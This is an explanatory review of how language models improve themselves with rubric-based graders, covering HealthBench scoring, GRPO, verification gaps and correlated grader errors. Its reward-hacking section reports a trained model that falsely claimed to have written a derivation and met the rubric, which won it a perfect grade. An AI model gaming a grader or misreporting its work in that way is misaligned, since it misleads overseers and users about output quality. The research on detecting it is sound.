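# Language models that improve themselves against explicit quality criteria: how it works and where it fails

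## How a language model can grade and improve its own work

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies have mostly improved such models with answers written by experts or ratings from people who compared two answers, both of which are slow and expensive to collect. Self-improvement means trying to get some of that material from the model instead. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a repeating process that runs without continuing human annotation or correction, with each round building on the output of the last. The process can use outside helpers, such as a separate model that grades the answers, as long as the cycle runs automatically. A model therefore counts as self-improving whether it grades its own work or a stronger system does.

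Much work since 2025 has focused on graders that check an answer against a list of explicit requirements instead of giving it a single overall mark.

### The parts of the loop

A self-improvement loop starts with a prompt, which is whatever a user writes to the model, and the model's answer. The answer then has to meet criteria, which are separately checkable requirements such as "asks which medicines the patient takes". A rubric, which some papers call a checklist, is a list of criteria for an answer, often weighted by importance. Facets are broad dimensions of quality, such as safety or communication, and each can include several criteria.

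A grader, also called a judge or a verifier, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The grader is usually another language model. If it is the model being improved, or a copy of that model, this is called self-grading. The verdicts are then used either to revise the answer or to change the model itself.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists two more components. The first is a source of criteria, which can be a physician, a fixed set of principles or a model that writes a new rubric for each prompt. The second is a rule for combining the separate verdicts into feedback usable in training.

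Grading criteria can be more or less detailed. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) borrow three terms from educational testing to describe the levels of detail. A holistic judgement is one overall verdict, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric is a set of statements that are each marked yes or no. Most of the training experiments use atomic rubrics because yes-or-no verdicts are easy to add up.

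### Scoring an answer

The usual way to add them up is a weighted average:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula with four weights: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

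Suppose an adult with a headache asks about ibuprofen, and the model answers, "Yes, ibuprofen often helps. You can take 400 mg with food, up to three times a day." An invented rubric with those weights might give this result.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which medicines the patient takes | 1.0 | not met | 0 |
| Gives a correct dose | 0.7 | met | 0.7 |
| Advises taking it with food | 0.3 | met | 0.3 |
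| Makes no false claim | 0.9 | met | 0.9 |

The score is 1.9 / 2.9, or about 0.66. Equal weights would give 0.75, which understates the problem because ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take blood thinners. Dividing by the total weight puts scores on the same scale for prompts with five criteria and prompts with twenty.

The alternative is a rubric-free judgement, in which the grader gets only the prompt and the answer and returns a mark such as 7 out of 10. Gunjal and colleagues also tried an intermediate method, in which the grader gets the whole rubric but still returns a single mark from 1 to 10. Using explicit criteria and scoring each criterion separately are therefore different design choices, and an experiment can test one without the other.

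### HealthBench

Much of the evidence on rubrics comes from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in May 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations, most of them generated by a model, and each ends with a message that the tested model must answer. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the rubrics. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026).

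The criteria carry between −10 and +10 points. Negative points penalise a fault, and a conversation's score is the sum of points for all the criteria that apply, divided by the total of the positive points only. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give a case where this matters. A clinician writes that a haemophilia patient is bleeding into a joint and that the blood pressure keeps dropping despite treatment. The rubric has four criteria:

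- +10 for telling the user to call for emergency help within the first two sentences
- −10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help
- +7 for mentioning fluids
- +8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor

The answer mentioned fluids but gave no dose and didn't tell the user to call for help. It earned 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, a score of −0.12. One of the first two criteria rewards advising an emergency call and the other penalizes almost the same omission, so leaving out that advice lowered the total by 20 points.

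Some negative points penalize an answer for leaving something out, so the model has to write more to avoid them. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a HealthBench conversation about neck pain in which the model loses 5 points for not advising the user to see a professional if certain symptoms worsen.

The original benchmark uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as its grader. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reprints the grader's instructions. In each call, the grader receives the conversation and one criterion, and returns a short explanation and a true-or-false verdict. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must satisfy all of them. For a criterion with negative points, "true" means that the fault is present. The overall result is the average score over conversations. The official scorer limits only that average to between 0 and 1, so a single dangerous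 answer can score below 0 and pull the average down.

How far to trust these verdicts depends partly on how often physicians agree with each other. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had judged the same answer on the same criterion, and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. GPT-4.1 scores 0.709 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, and it agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other.

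Scores also depend heavily on which model does the grading. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) had three models grade Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. Qwen3-32B gave itself 0.288, Kimi-K2-Instruct gave it 0.250 and GPT-4.1 gave it 0.147. Absolute HealthBench scores from different graders are therefore not comparable.

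HealthBench is still in use. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) lists it and a successor, HealthBench Professional, among the company's health evaluations. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for response length (*InclusionMed*, 2026), which seems sensible because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion.

### Revising one answer, or changing the model

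The simplest use of the verdicts is to give them back to the model and ask for another draft. In the ibuprofen case, the second draft would ask about other medicines. Self-Refine, a method from 2023, works roughly this way. It doesn't change the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. (Papers also call these weights, but here "weight" means how much a criterion counts.) The next person with a headache therefore gets the same flawed first draft unless the model grades and revises it again, which takes the same amount of computation.

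Lasting improvement requires training, which changes the parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, the training program adjusts the parameters to make the model more likely to write a given answer to a given prompt. The model can produce these answers itself. A self-improvement loop can keep the best of several attempts, for example, or use answers that the model has revised against written principles, as in the first stage of Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022). The model learns to imitate whole answers, including their weaknesses. Fine-tuning can also make a model much worse. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the ideal answers that come with the easier HealthBench conversations, its score on HealthBench Hard fell from 0.199 to almost zero. They think the lack of step-by-step reasoning in those answers contributed.

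In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers rather than copying finished ones. Each answer receives a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The method only requires a way to produce the score, and a grader with a rubric can do that for questions with no single correct answer. Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024) used the model itself as the grader, and Ye and colleagues later combined self-grading with physicians' rubrics.

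Most of the rubric experiments use a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers: 16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, 4 in those of Ye and colleagues. The program then compares each answer's score with the group's average and divides by the spread of the scores:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

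If four answers score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. The best answer gets an advantage $A$ of about +1.4, the worst gets about −1.4, and the two in the middle get 0. Training then raises the probability of the best answer and lowers that of the worst, but limits how far a single step can go.

Under this formula, the model learns nothing from a prompt if all the answers in the group get the same score, so the score should differ whenever the answers differ in quality, as *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) stresses. Training still makes the best of four poor answers more likely. The program also merges the separate verdicts into one number before it updates the model, so even with a detailed rubric, the update does not identify which sentence raised the score.

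Small choices in the scoring rule matter for the same reason. Ye and colleagues raise any negative score to zero during training, so a bad answer and a worse one can get the same score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead prevents negative scores by giving an answer credit for every fault it avoids, then dividing its points by the total of all the points, ignoring their signs. Under this rule, the haemophilia answer would score 7 / 35, or 0.20, instead of −0.12.

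A model that grades itself with HealthBench's criteria still depends on outside information, because physicians decided what a good answer must contain. It is therefore debatable whether this counts as self-improvement.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Nobody can directly compute how good a medical answer is, so training maximises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality people want. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward goes up while real quality stays flat or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects it with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. Early in training, the score and the quality tend to rise together. Under stronger optimisation, the model moves towards unusual kinds of answers that the evaluator judges unreliably, and the score can then rise without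 an improvement in quality.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. Across all possible ways for a system to behave, including randomised ones, this can hold only if one of the two reward functions is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. Careful wording alone therefore cannot make a rubric safe in general, though a real training run may still avoid reward hacking because it explores only a small part of those possibilities.

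Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways a rubric score can mislead, and the ibuprofen example can illustrate both. First, the grader may give credit for a criterion the answer doesn't meet, for instance by accepting "this advice takes your other medicines into account" as a question about those medicines. Second, the grader may judge every criterion correctly, but the rubric may leave something out. An answer could satisfy all four criteria and still run to two thousand words, making the dose hard to find.

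Wang, Shi and colleagues found an extreme case of undeserved credit. They trained a Qwen2.5 model by reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-32B as the grader, and gave it a physics problem that called for a derivation. The model wrote that it had presented the derivation, that the sections had clear labels and that the response met the rubric criteria, but the excerpt from its answer contains no derivation. The grader gave this answer 1.000 and gave 0.648 to an answer from a differently trained model that contained actual formulas.

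### The claim in three parts

Researchers often make strong claims for explicit criteria. Shan and Shao write that rubrics can develop together with the model and so allow continual self-improvement without external supervision, and that reward models that give a single score cannot offer this. Chen and colleagues also expect self-generated rubrics to drive open-ended growth in what models can do. These arguments combine three claims that need different tests.

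One claim is that separate criteria improve judgement. Testing this requires the same grader to assess the same answers with and without the criteria, and people must already have established which answers are better.

Another claim is that better judgement improves the answers. It may not, because a model might recognise a flaw and still be unable to write anything better. A fair test keeps the model, the prompts and the amount of training fixed, changes only the scoring method, and then measures the answers with something other than that score.

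The most ambitious claim is that the gains hold up when the process is repeated. Each round of training changes the model's answers and, if the model grades itself, the grader too, so a rubric that picked out the better answers in round one may no longer do so in round five. Testing this claim requires several rounds and a measure of quality that is never used in training.

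## Why separate criteria might make self-improvement possible

The data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, implies that a model cannot add information about the world by processing its own output. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept this limit but argue that self-improvement is still possible, because a model may have knowledge that it seldom uses when it writes, and self-training can make that knowledge easier to use.

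Solving a sudoku, for example, takes search, whereas checking a finished grid only takes looking for repeated numbers in the rows, columns and boxes. A model that completes one grid in ten correctly but reliably spots the correct ones could attempt each puzzle many times, keep the grids that pass and train on them. It would then solve more puzzles on the first try, even though it had learned no new facts about sudoku. This depends on the model being better at checking answers than at producing them, which varies by model and task.

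### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this advantage into something measurable. A model writes many answers to each question, a grader scores them, and the scores determine how much each answer counts. In the simplest version, rejected answers count for nothing. The generation–verification gap is the change in average quality that results:

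$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f)$$

$f$ is the model that writes, and $g$ is the grader. $J$ is the true average quality, such as the share of correct answers. $\hat{u}_g$ is the grader's score, and $w$ converts scores into weights. In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in half of its attempts. When it grades those attempts, it accepts 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 40 correct and 20 wrong answers, so accuracy is 67% among the accepted answers compared with 50% among all attempts, a gap of 17 percentage points. The gap is zero if the grader accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative if it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate.

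A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, and its remaining mistakes are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement and then averages over questions:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(f, g) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{J_x(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J_x(f)}{U_{\max} - J_x(f)}\right]$$

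$J_x$ is the average quality on question $x$ and $U_{\max}$ is the highest possible quality. In the example, the relative gap is 17/50, or about a third.

A round of training works only if the answers differ in quality, the verdicts carry information about which answers are better, and the trained model matches the quality of the selected answers. If training loses at most $\varepsilon$ in quality, the improvement is at least the gap in average quality between the selected answers and the model's original answers, minus $\varepsilon$. The improvement can also exceed the gap for uninteresting reasons. Qwen-1.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters did so after one round because they had learned to put the answer in the required format. This is a good reason to measure the gap directly instead of comparing scores before and after training.

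Song and colleagues did so for base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. The table shows the results for Qwen-2 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The grader explained its reasoning, gave a mark from 1 to 10, and rejected anything below 8.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap | Relative gap |
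|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.6 points | 1.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 points | 10.0% |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 points | 13.7% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 points | 14.3% |

With this type of grading, the relative gap rose steadily with the computation used to train the model, while the plain gap had no clear trend. Larger models could therefore remove a larger share of their remaining mistakes, but the gain was still only two or three points.

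How the grader was asked for a verdict also mattered a great deal. Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, but some of their measurements complicate this. When the grader only labelled answers "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the program kept those with the highest probability of "Correct", the smallest Qwen-2 and Llama-2 models had gaps of two to three points. The same method gave the much larger Qwen-1.5 14B a gap of about −6 points.

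Results on other tasks were more extreme. On 288 small sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% and had a gap of 17 points, while the smaller Qwen-2 models had gaps of almost zero. Sudoku solutions are easy to check in principle, but that doesn't help a model that can't carry out the check. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, no Qwen-2 model had a gap of even one point, although the largest answered 41% of them correctly.

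These are old models, and newer ones seem to gain less from checking themselves. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine tasks, using a similar measure. Models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families gained almost nothing from grading their own answers, probably because they already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Graders were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from a model whose answers resembled their own. To help a model like Qwen3, criteria have to add something that it doesn't get from rereading its answer.

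### Sharpening and its ceiling

Huang and colleagues describe self-training as sharpening, which means moving probability towards the answers that the model itself rates highest. A fully sharpened model $\hat{\pi}$ always gives the top-rated one:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) \approx \arg\max_y \, r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$$

The self-reward $r_{\text{self}}$ can be any score that comes from the model alone, including the model's verdict when asked to judge an answer. In the proofs and most of the experiments, it is the log probability that the model assigns to the whole answer.

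A language model may need training to produce the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, because it writes one word at a time. Suppose it starts an answer with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time, and that "A" has three equally likely continuations while "B" has only one. Each complete answer starting with "A" then has a probability of 20%, and the one starting with "B" has 40%. A model that always picks the most likely next word starts with "A" and misses the most likely answer. Finding the most likely answer can require an impractical amount of search when answers are long, even though the probability of any given answer is easy to compute.

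The training method samples several answers, keeps the one with the highest self-reward and fine-tunes the model on it. With 50 samples per question, this raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% on competition maths, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on GSM8K. The baseline was the original model picking the most likely next word each time. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a different self-reward, agreement with the majority of the model's own answers. The early gains were similar to those from training on the correct answers.

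Sharpening also has a ceiling, because a fully sharpened model is only as accurate as its top-rated answers. Suppose a model answers "12" to a maths problem 40% of the time and "15" 35% of the time, and rates "12" higher. If "15" is correct, sharpening reduces its accuracy on this problem from 35% to zero. Self-training raises overall accuracy only if the model's top-rated answer is right on enough other problems to make up for such losses. Huang and colleagues found that with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, choosing the top-rated answer from more samples sometimes lowered accuracy, because short answers have a higher probability and leave out useful reasoning.

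Reaching the ceiling can also be expensive. If $y^*(x)$ is the top-rated answer to question $x$, the cost depends on how rarely the original model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ produces it:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

An answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts takes about 1,000 attempts to find. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities can avoid needing about that many attempts. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can find such answers in fewer attempts under some further assumptions.

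In their experiments, however, fifty attempts almost always included at least one correct answer. Some of the tasks were multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, so guessing would explain part of this. Still, it suggests that these models often failed because they couldn't identify the correct answer among their attempts, and better grading could help them do so.

### Checking facts

Factual questions look like the worst case for self-improvement. To check whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, a model has to know the capital, which is all it needs to answer the question. The near-zero gaps on Natural Questions are consistent with this, as is Lu and colleagues' finding that checking helps less on tasks that depend on recall than on maths and logic.

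Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that when a model has only partly learned a fact, checking it can nevertheless be easier than stating it. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to judge statements about a fact before they could state it themselves. More training usually closed this gap. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the original facts collapsed, while their ability to judge statements about them declined more slowly.

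Commercial models have similar gaps. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When asked to check scores instead, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones.

That seems to leave a lot of room for self-improvement, but the researchers supplied the incorrect scores. A model probably finds it harder to reject its own wrong answers, since the same faulty memory can lead it to give an answer and then approve it. When the models judged their own answers on Natural Questions, the gap almost disappeared. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether a model could use its advantage in checking to improve itself.

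They also found that after training on a new version of a fact, the models gave the new version in their answers but accepted both versions as correct. If this carries over to medicine, a model could recommend a revised dose in its own answers and still give full marks to an answer with the outdated dose.

### The case for criteria

All these experiments graded each answer as a whole. One argument for using separate criteria instead is that each judgement becomes easier. A grader scoring a reply about ibuprofen out of 10 has to decide what matters, how much it matters and whether the reply contains it. If the criterion is that the reply asks which medicines the patient takes, the grader only has to decide whether the reply contains that question.

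Part of the difficulty of grading has moved to whoever wrote the criterion. A grader applying the criterion "Gives a correct dose" still has to know the dose, so all the problems of checking facts remain. With "Recommends no more than 400 mg at a time", the grader only has to read the answer, because the criterion contains the knowledge. So grading may be easier because the criterion supplies information, and it matters where that information came from.

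Separate verdicts also show where an answer went wrong. A failed criterion identifies the missing question, whereas a mark of 6 out of 10 gives the model little idea of what to change. This should help most when the model revises an answer, because GRPO training uses only the combined score.

The more mathematical argument is that the errors in many separate verdicts can average out. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, derive an upper limit on the probability that a rubric picks the worse of two answers. In the simplest case, where all criteria have equal weight and are equally reliable, it is:

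$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \leq \exp\left(-\frac{m\mu^2}{2\sigma^2[1 + (m-1)\rho]}\right)$$

There are $m$ criteria. On average, each one favours the better answer by $\mu$, with random variation $\sigma$, and the errors on any two criteria have correlation $\rho$. If $\rho$ is zero, the limit keeps falling towards zero as the list grows. If $\rho$ is above zero, the limit levels off at $\exp(-\mu^2/2\sigma^2\rho)$, and further criteria then barely help. The formula assumes that $\mu$ is positive. Adding criteria that tend to favour the worse answer does harm.

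An example makes the role of correlation clearer. Answer A meets 7 of 10 equally important criteria and answer B meets 4. The grader judges each criterion correctly with a probability of 0.8. On average it credits A with 7 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 6.2 criteria and B with 4 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.2 = 4.4, so A leads by 1.8. If the errors are independent, each of the 20 verdicts has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the standard deviation of the lead is $\sqrt{20 \times 0.16}$, or about 1.8. The lead is therefore about one standard deviation above zero, and A outscores B about 84% of the time by the normal approximation. (An exact calculation gives A a 77% chance of winning and a 13% chance of a tie, so 84% in effect counts ties as half a win.)

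With 40 criteria in the same proportions, A's average lead is four times as large but its standard deviation only doubles, so A wins about 98% of the time.

Now suppose all the verdicts flip together, for instance because the grader misunderstood the question. With probability 0.8 they are all correct and A wins by 7 to 4. Otherwise they are all wrong and B wins by 6 to 3. So A wins 80% of the time, however long the list is.

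A real grader probably falls between these cases. Suppose it misunderstands the question one time in ten and then gets every verdict wrong. The rest of the time, it makes independent errors on one criterion in nine. Each verdict is still correct 80% of the time, but A's chances can't exceed 90%, however long the list is.

| Errors | 10 criteria | 40 criteria | Very long list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 84% | 98% | almost 100% |
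| Partly shared | 86% | 90% | 90% |
| All shared | 80% | 80% | 80% |

On the short list, a grader with partly shared errors does slightly better than one with independent errors, because it makes fewer mistakes whenever it has understood the question. On longer lists it does worse. Most tests of graders report the accuracy of single verdicts, but that accuracy is the same in every row, so it cannot predict how well a long rubric will work.

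Shared errors can also do damage without reversing a ranking. If the grader wrongly credits every answer with asking about other medicines, the criterion adds the same amount to every score, so the model gets no reward for starting to ask.

### How independent the errors are

The best measurements of shared errors come from panels in which several models judge the same item. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To express how much their errors overlapped, Kohli calculated an effective number of independent votes:

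$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. The denominator has the same form as the bracket in the limit derived by Shen and colleagues. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Errors are even more correlated among judges from the same family. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, measured an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them.

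In a self-improvement loop with a rubric, one model judges many criteria, rather than many models judging one item. Asking it separate questions might make its errors less correlated than those of similar judges, or a single misreading might affect its scores on every criterion. High correlations between its scores are not enough to show that its errors are shared. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), GPT-4o's scores for correctness, completeness and style mostly rose and fell together, but good answers may really be better in all three respects.

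*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) gets closer by removing the part of essay scores explained by the essay's overall quality and the judge's severity. What remained still had an average correlation of 0.26 across the traits scored by a single judge, with individual judges ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. If errors on yes-or-no criteria overlapped that much, 10 criteria would be worth about 3 independent ones and 40 would be worth about 3.5. This is only a rough guide, because essay traits are broader than most criteria and the measured correlation depended heavily on how the researchers calibrated the scores.

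Some of the overlap comes from grading several criteria in the same call. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) documents that a verdict on one criterion can change with the other criteria on the list, even when the answer stays the same. Judging each criterion in a separate call, as HealthBench does, should prevent this, but the grader can still misjudge the answer in the same way in every call.

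Using a different grader may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports on 84 verdicts on single criteria that one grader got wrong with high confidence. Three language models judged the same cases and repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected if their errors had been independent. The overlap is probably smaller for ordinary errors, but confident errors are the hardest to catch.

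Some evidence suggests that different checks by the same model can complement each other. Song and colleagues had Qwen-2 72B grade its maths answers with a simple label, a reasoned verdict and a reasoned mark out of 10. Used separately, these methods had gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points. When the program kept only the answers that passed all three, the gap was 3.7 points. All three methods assessed the same quality. Criteria for different qualities might complement each other more, but the experiment did not test that.

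Criteria can therefore help a model improve itself only to the extent that they add information to the judgement or make its errors more independent. The added information can come from the model itself. A model may have learned that ibuprofen is risky with blood thinners but leave this out when answering a question about a headache. If it is prompted to list what a good answer needs, it may include the interaction, and the resulting criterion brings that information into the grading. A model's own criteria would not expose a blind spot, which is a defect that the model neither avoids when writing nor detects when grading. For example, a model that has never learned about the interaction will not ask about blood thinners, write a criterion that requires the question, or mark down an answer that omits it. A criterion written by a physician could expose the gap.

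## Whether graders judge better with separate criteria

A grader can break a judgement into parts by listing the claims in an answer and checking each one, or by listing what a good answer needs and looking for each item. Papers call both methods "decomposition", but only the second list resembles a rubric, and the two methods can give opposite results.

### Splitting the answer or splitting the standard

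*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared judging an answer claim by claim with judging it as a whole. The grader received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labeled the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported. Zhang changed only the grading method, keeping the inputs and the level of detail in the instructions constant. The grader either split the candidate into claims and looked for each one in the reference, split the reference into claims and looked for each one in the candidate, or judged the candidate as a whole.

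The table shows the share of correct labels on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that each have several correct answers.

| Grader | Splits the candidate | Judges it as a whole | Splits the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.75% | 85.00% | 97.50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.50% | 81.00% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.50% | 72.00% | 93.25% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.00% | 69.75% | 86.75% |

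All four graders did better when they judged the whole answer than when they split the candidate, by 7.25 to 15.5 points. Half of the candidates were exact copies of the reference, and the graders nearly always labelled those correctly. The others contained only the first half of the reference's answers. Everything in them could be true, so a grader that checked only the claims they contained found nothing wrong. GPT-4.1 labelled 16% of them as incomplete when it split the candidate, 46.5% when it judged the whole answer, and 87% when it split the reference. In a smaller test, telling the grader to consider completeness while it split the candidate did not close the gap.

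On TruthfulQA, the wrong candidate answers were common misconceptions, so the error was in a claim the answer made. All four graders were at least as accurate when they judged answers claim by claim as when they judged them whole, and Gemini Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about three points more accurate. Zhang suggests that checking claim by claim helps a grader find contradictions but doesn't give it a list of what is missing.

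The ASQA results favor the method that splits the reference, because the labels depend on almost exactly what that method checks. When Zhang labelled 60 of the answers by hand, nine incomplete ASQA answers counted as fully supported. One gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment but left out its passage, which the reference also covered. With these labels, the order of the methods reversed. Splitting the candidate gave 54 or 55 correct labels, judging the whole gave 52 or 53, and splitting the reference gave 50 to 52. The differences are tiny, but they show that the best method depends on whether omissions should count as errors.

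In the ibuprofen example they should, because the worst fault is the missing question about other medicines. Zhang's results therefore support rubrics more strongly than the headline comparison suggests. But they don't show how well graders judge without criteria, because the instructions for judging the whole answer listed correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and resistance to style bias.

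### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

Most open-ended prompts have no reference answer to split into criteria, so a model often has to write the criteria itself. Doing so can make its judgments less accurate. Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a set of hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. It picked the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with a rubric written from the prompt alone. Guessing would give 50%. Tied scores may explain part of the shortfall, since generic criteria often give both answers the same total.

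Their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, tries to produce better criteria in five steps:

1. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write four sample answers. A model reads the prompt and the samples and proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the eight samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. "Gives safety advice", for example, might become "asks which medicines the patient takes" and "says when to see a doctor".
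3. A filter removes inverted criteria, which reward the worse answer. It has no human labels, so it discards any criterion that favours answers from the small Llama 3 8B over answers from GPT-4o. A model also removes criteria that largely repeat others.
4. Splitting and filtering continue until the filters have rejected 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.
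5. The program sets weights that reduce the influence of criteria whose verdicts tend to rise and fall together.

Shen and colleagues want criteria that distinguish better answers from worse ones, cover all the relevant qualities and don't repeat each other. They derive these aims from a general form of their limit on grading errors, which gets tighter as this ratio grows:

$$\Xi = \frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w}$$

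The vector $w$ contains the weights, $\mu$ measures how strongly each criterion favours the better answer, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the criteria's errors vary and overlap. Adding useful criteria and removing those that favour the worse answer increases the numerator, while removing repetition reduces the denominator.

Estimating $\mu$ requires labelled answers, so the method estimates only $\Sigma$, from scores on unlabelled answers, and sets the weights to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Suppose two criteria have a correlation of 0.9, a third is independent of both, and all three have a variance of 1. The weights are then about 0.73, 0.73 and 1, so the two correlated criteria have a combined weight of about 1.45 instead of 2. This removes only part of the double counting, because if all three criteria were equally informative, weights of about 0.53,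 0.53 and 1 would maximize the ratio.

The next table gives the share of pairs in which the grader chose the better answer. PPE is a set of 10,200 human choices between chatbot answers.

| Method | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
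| Rubric from the prompt and samples | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Recursive method, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Recursive method, adjusted weights | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

The full method beat grading without a rubric in all four columns, by 4 to 17.7 points. The largest gain, on JudgeBench, depended heavily on another model. It shrank to 6.7 points when all the samples came from GPT-4o, whose accuracy was then 62.3%. A sample from Gemini may contain the solution to a problem that GPT-4o gets wrong, and criteria based on that sample can pass the solution on to the grader. A model improving itself alone wouldn't have this outside signal.

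The filter for inverted criteria can also remove valid ones. For example, if GPT-4o pads its answers more than Llama 3 8B does, a criterion that correctly penalises padding will look inverted.

### Criteria from the grader's own mistakes

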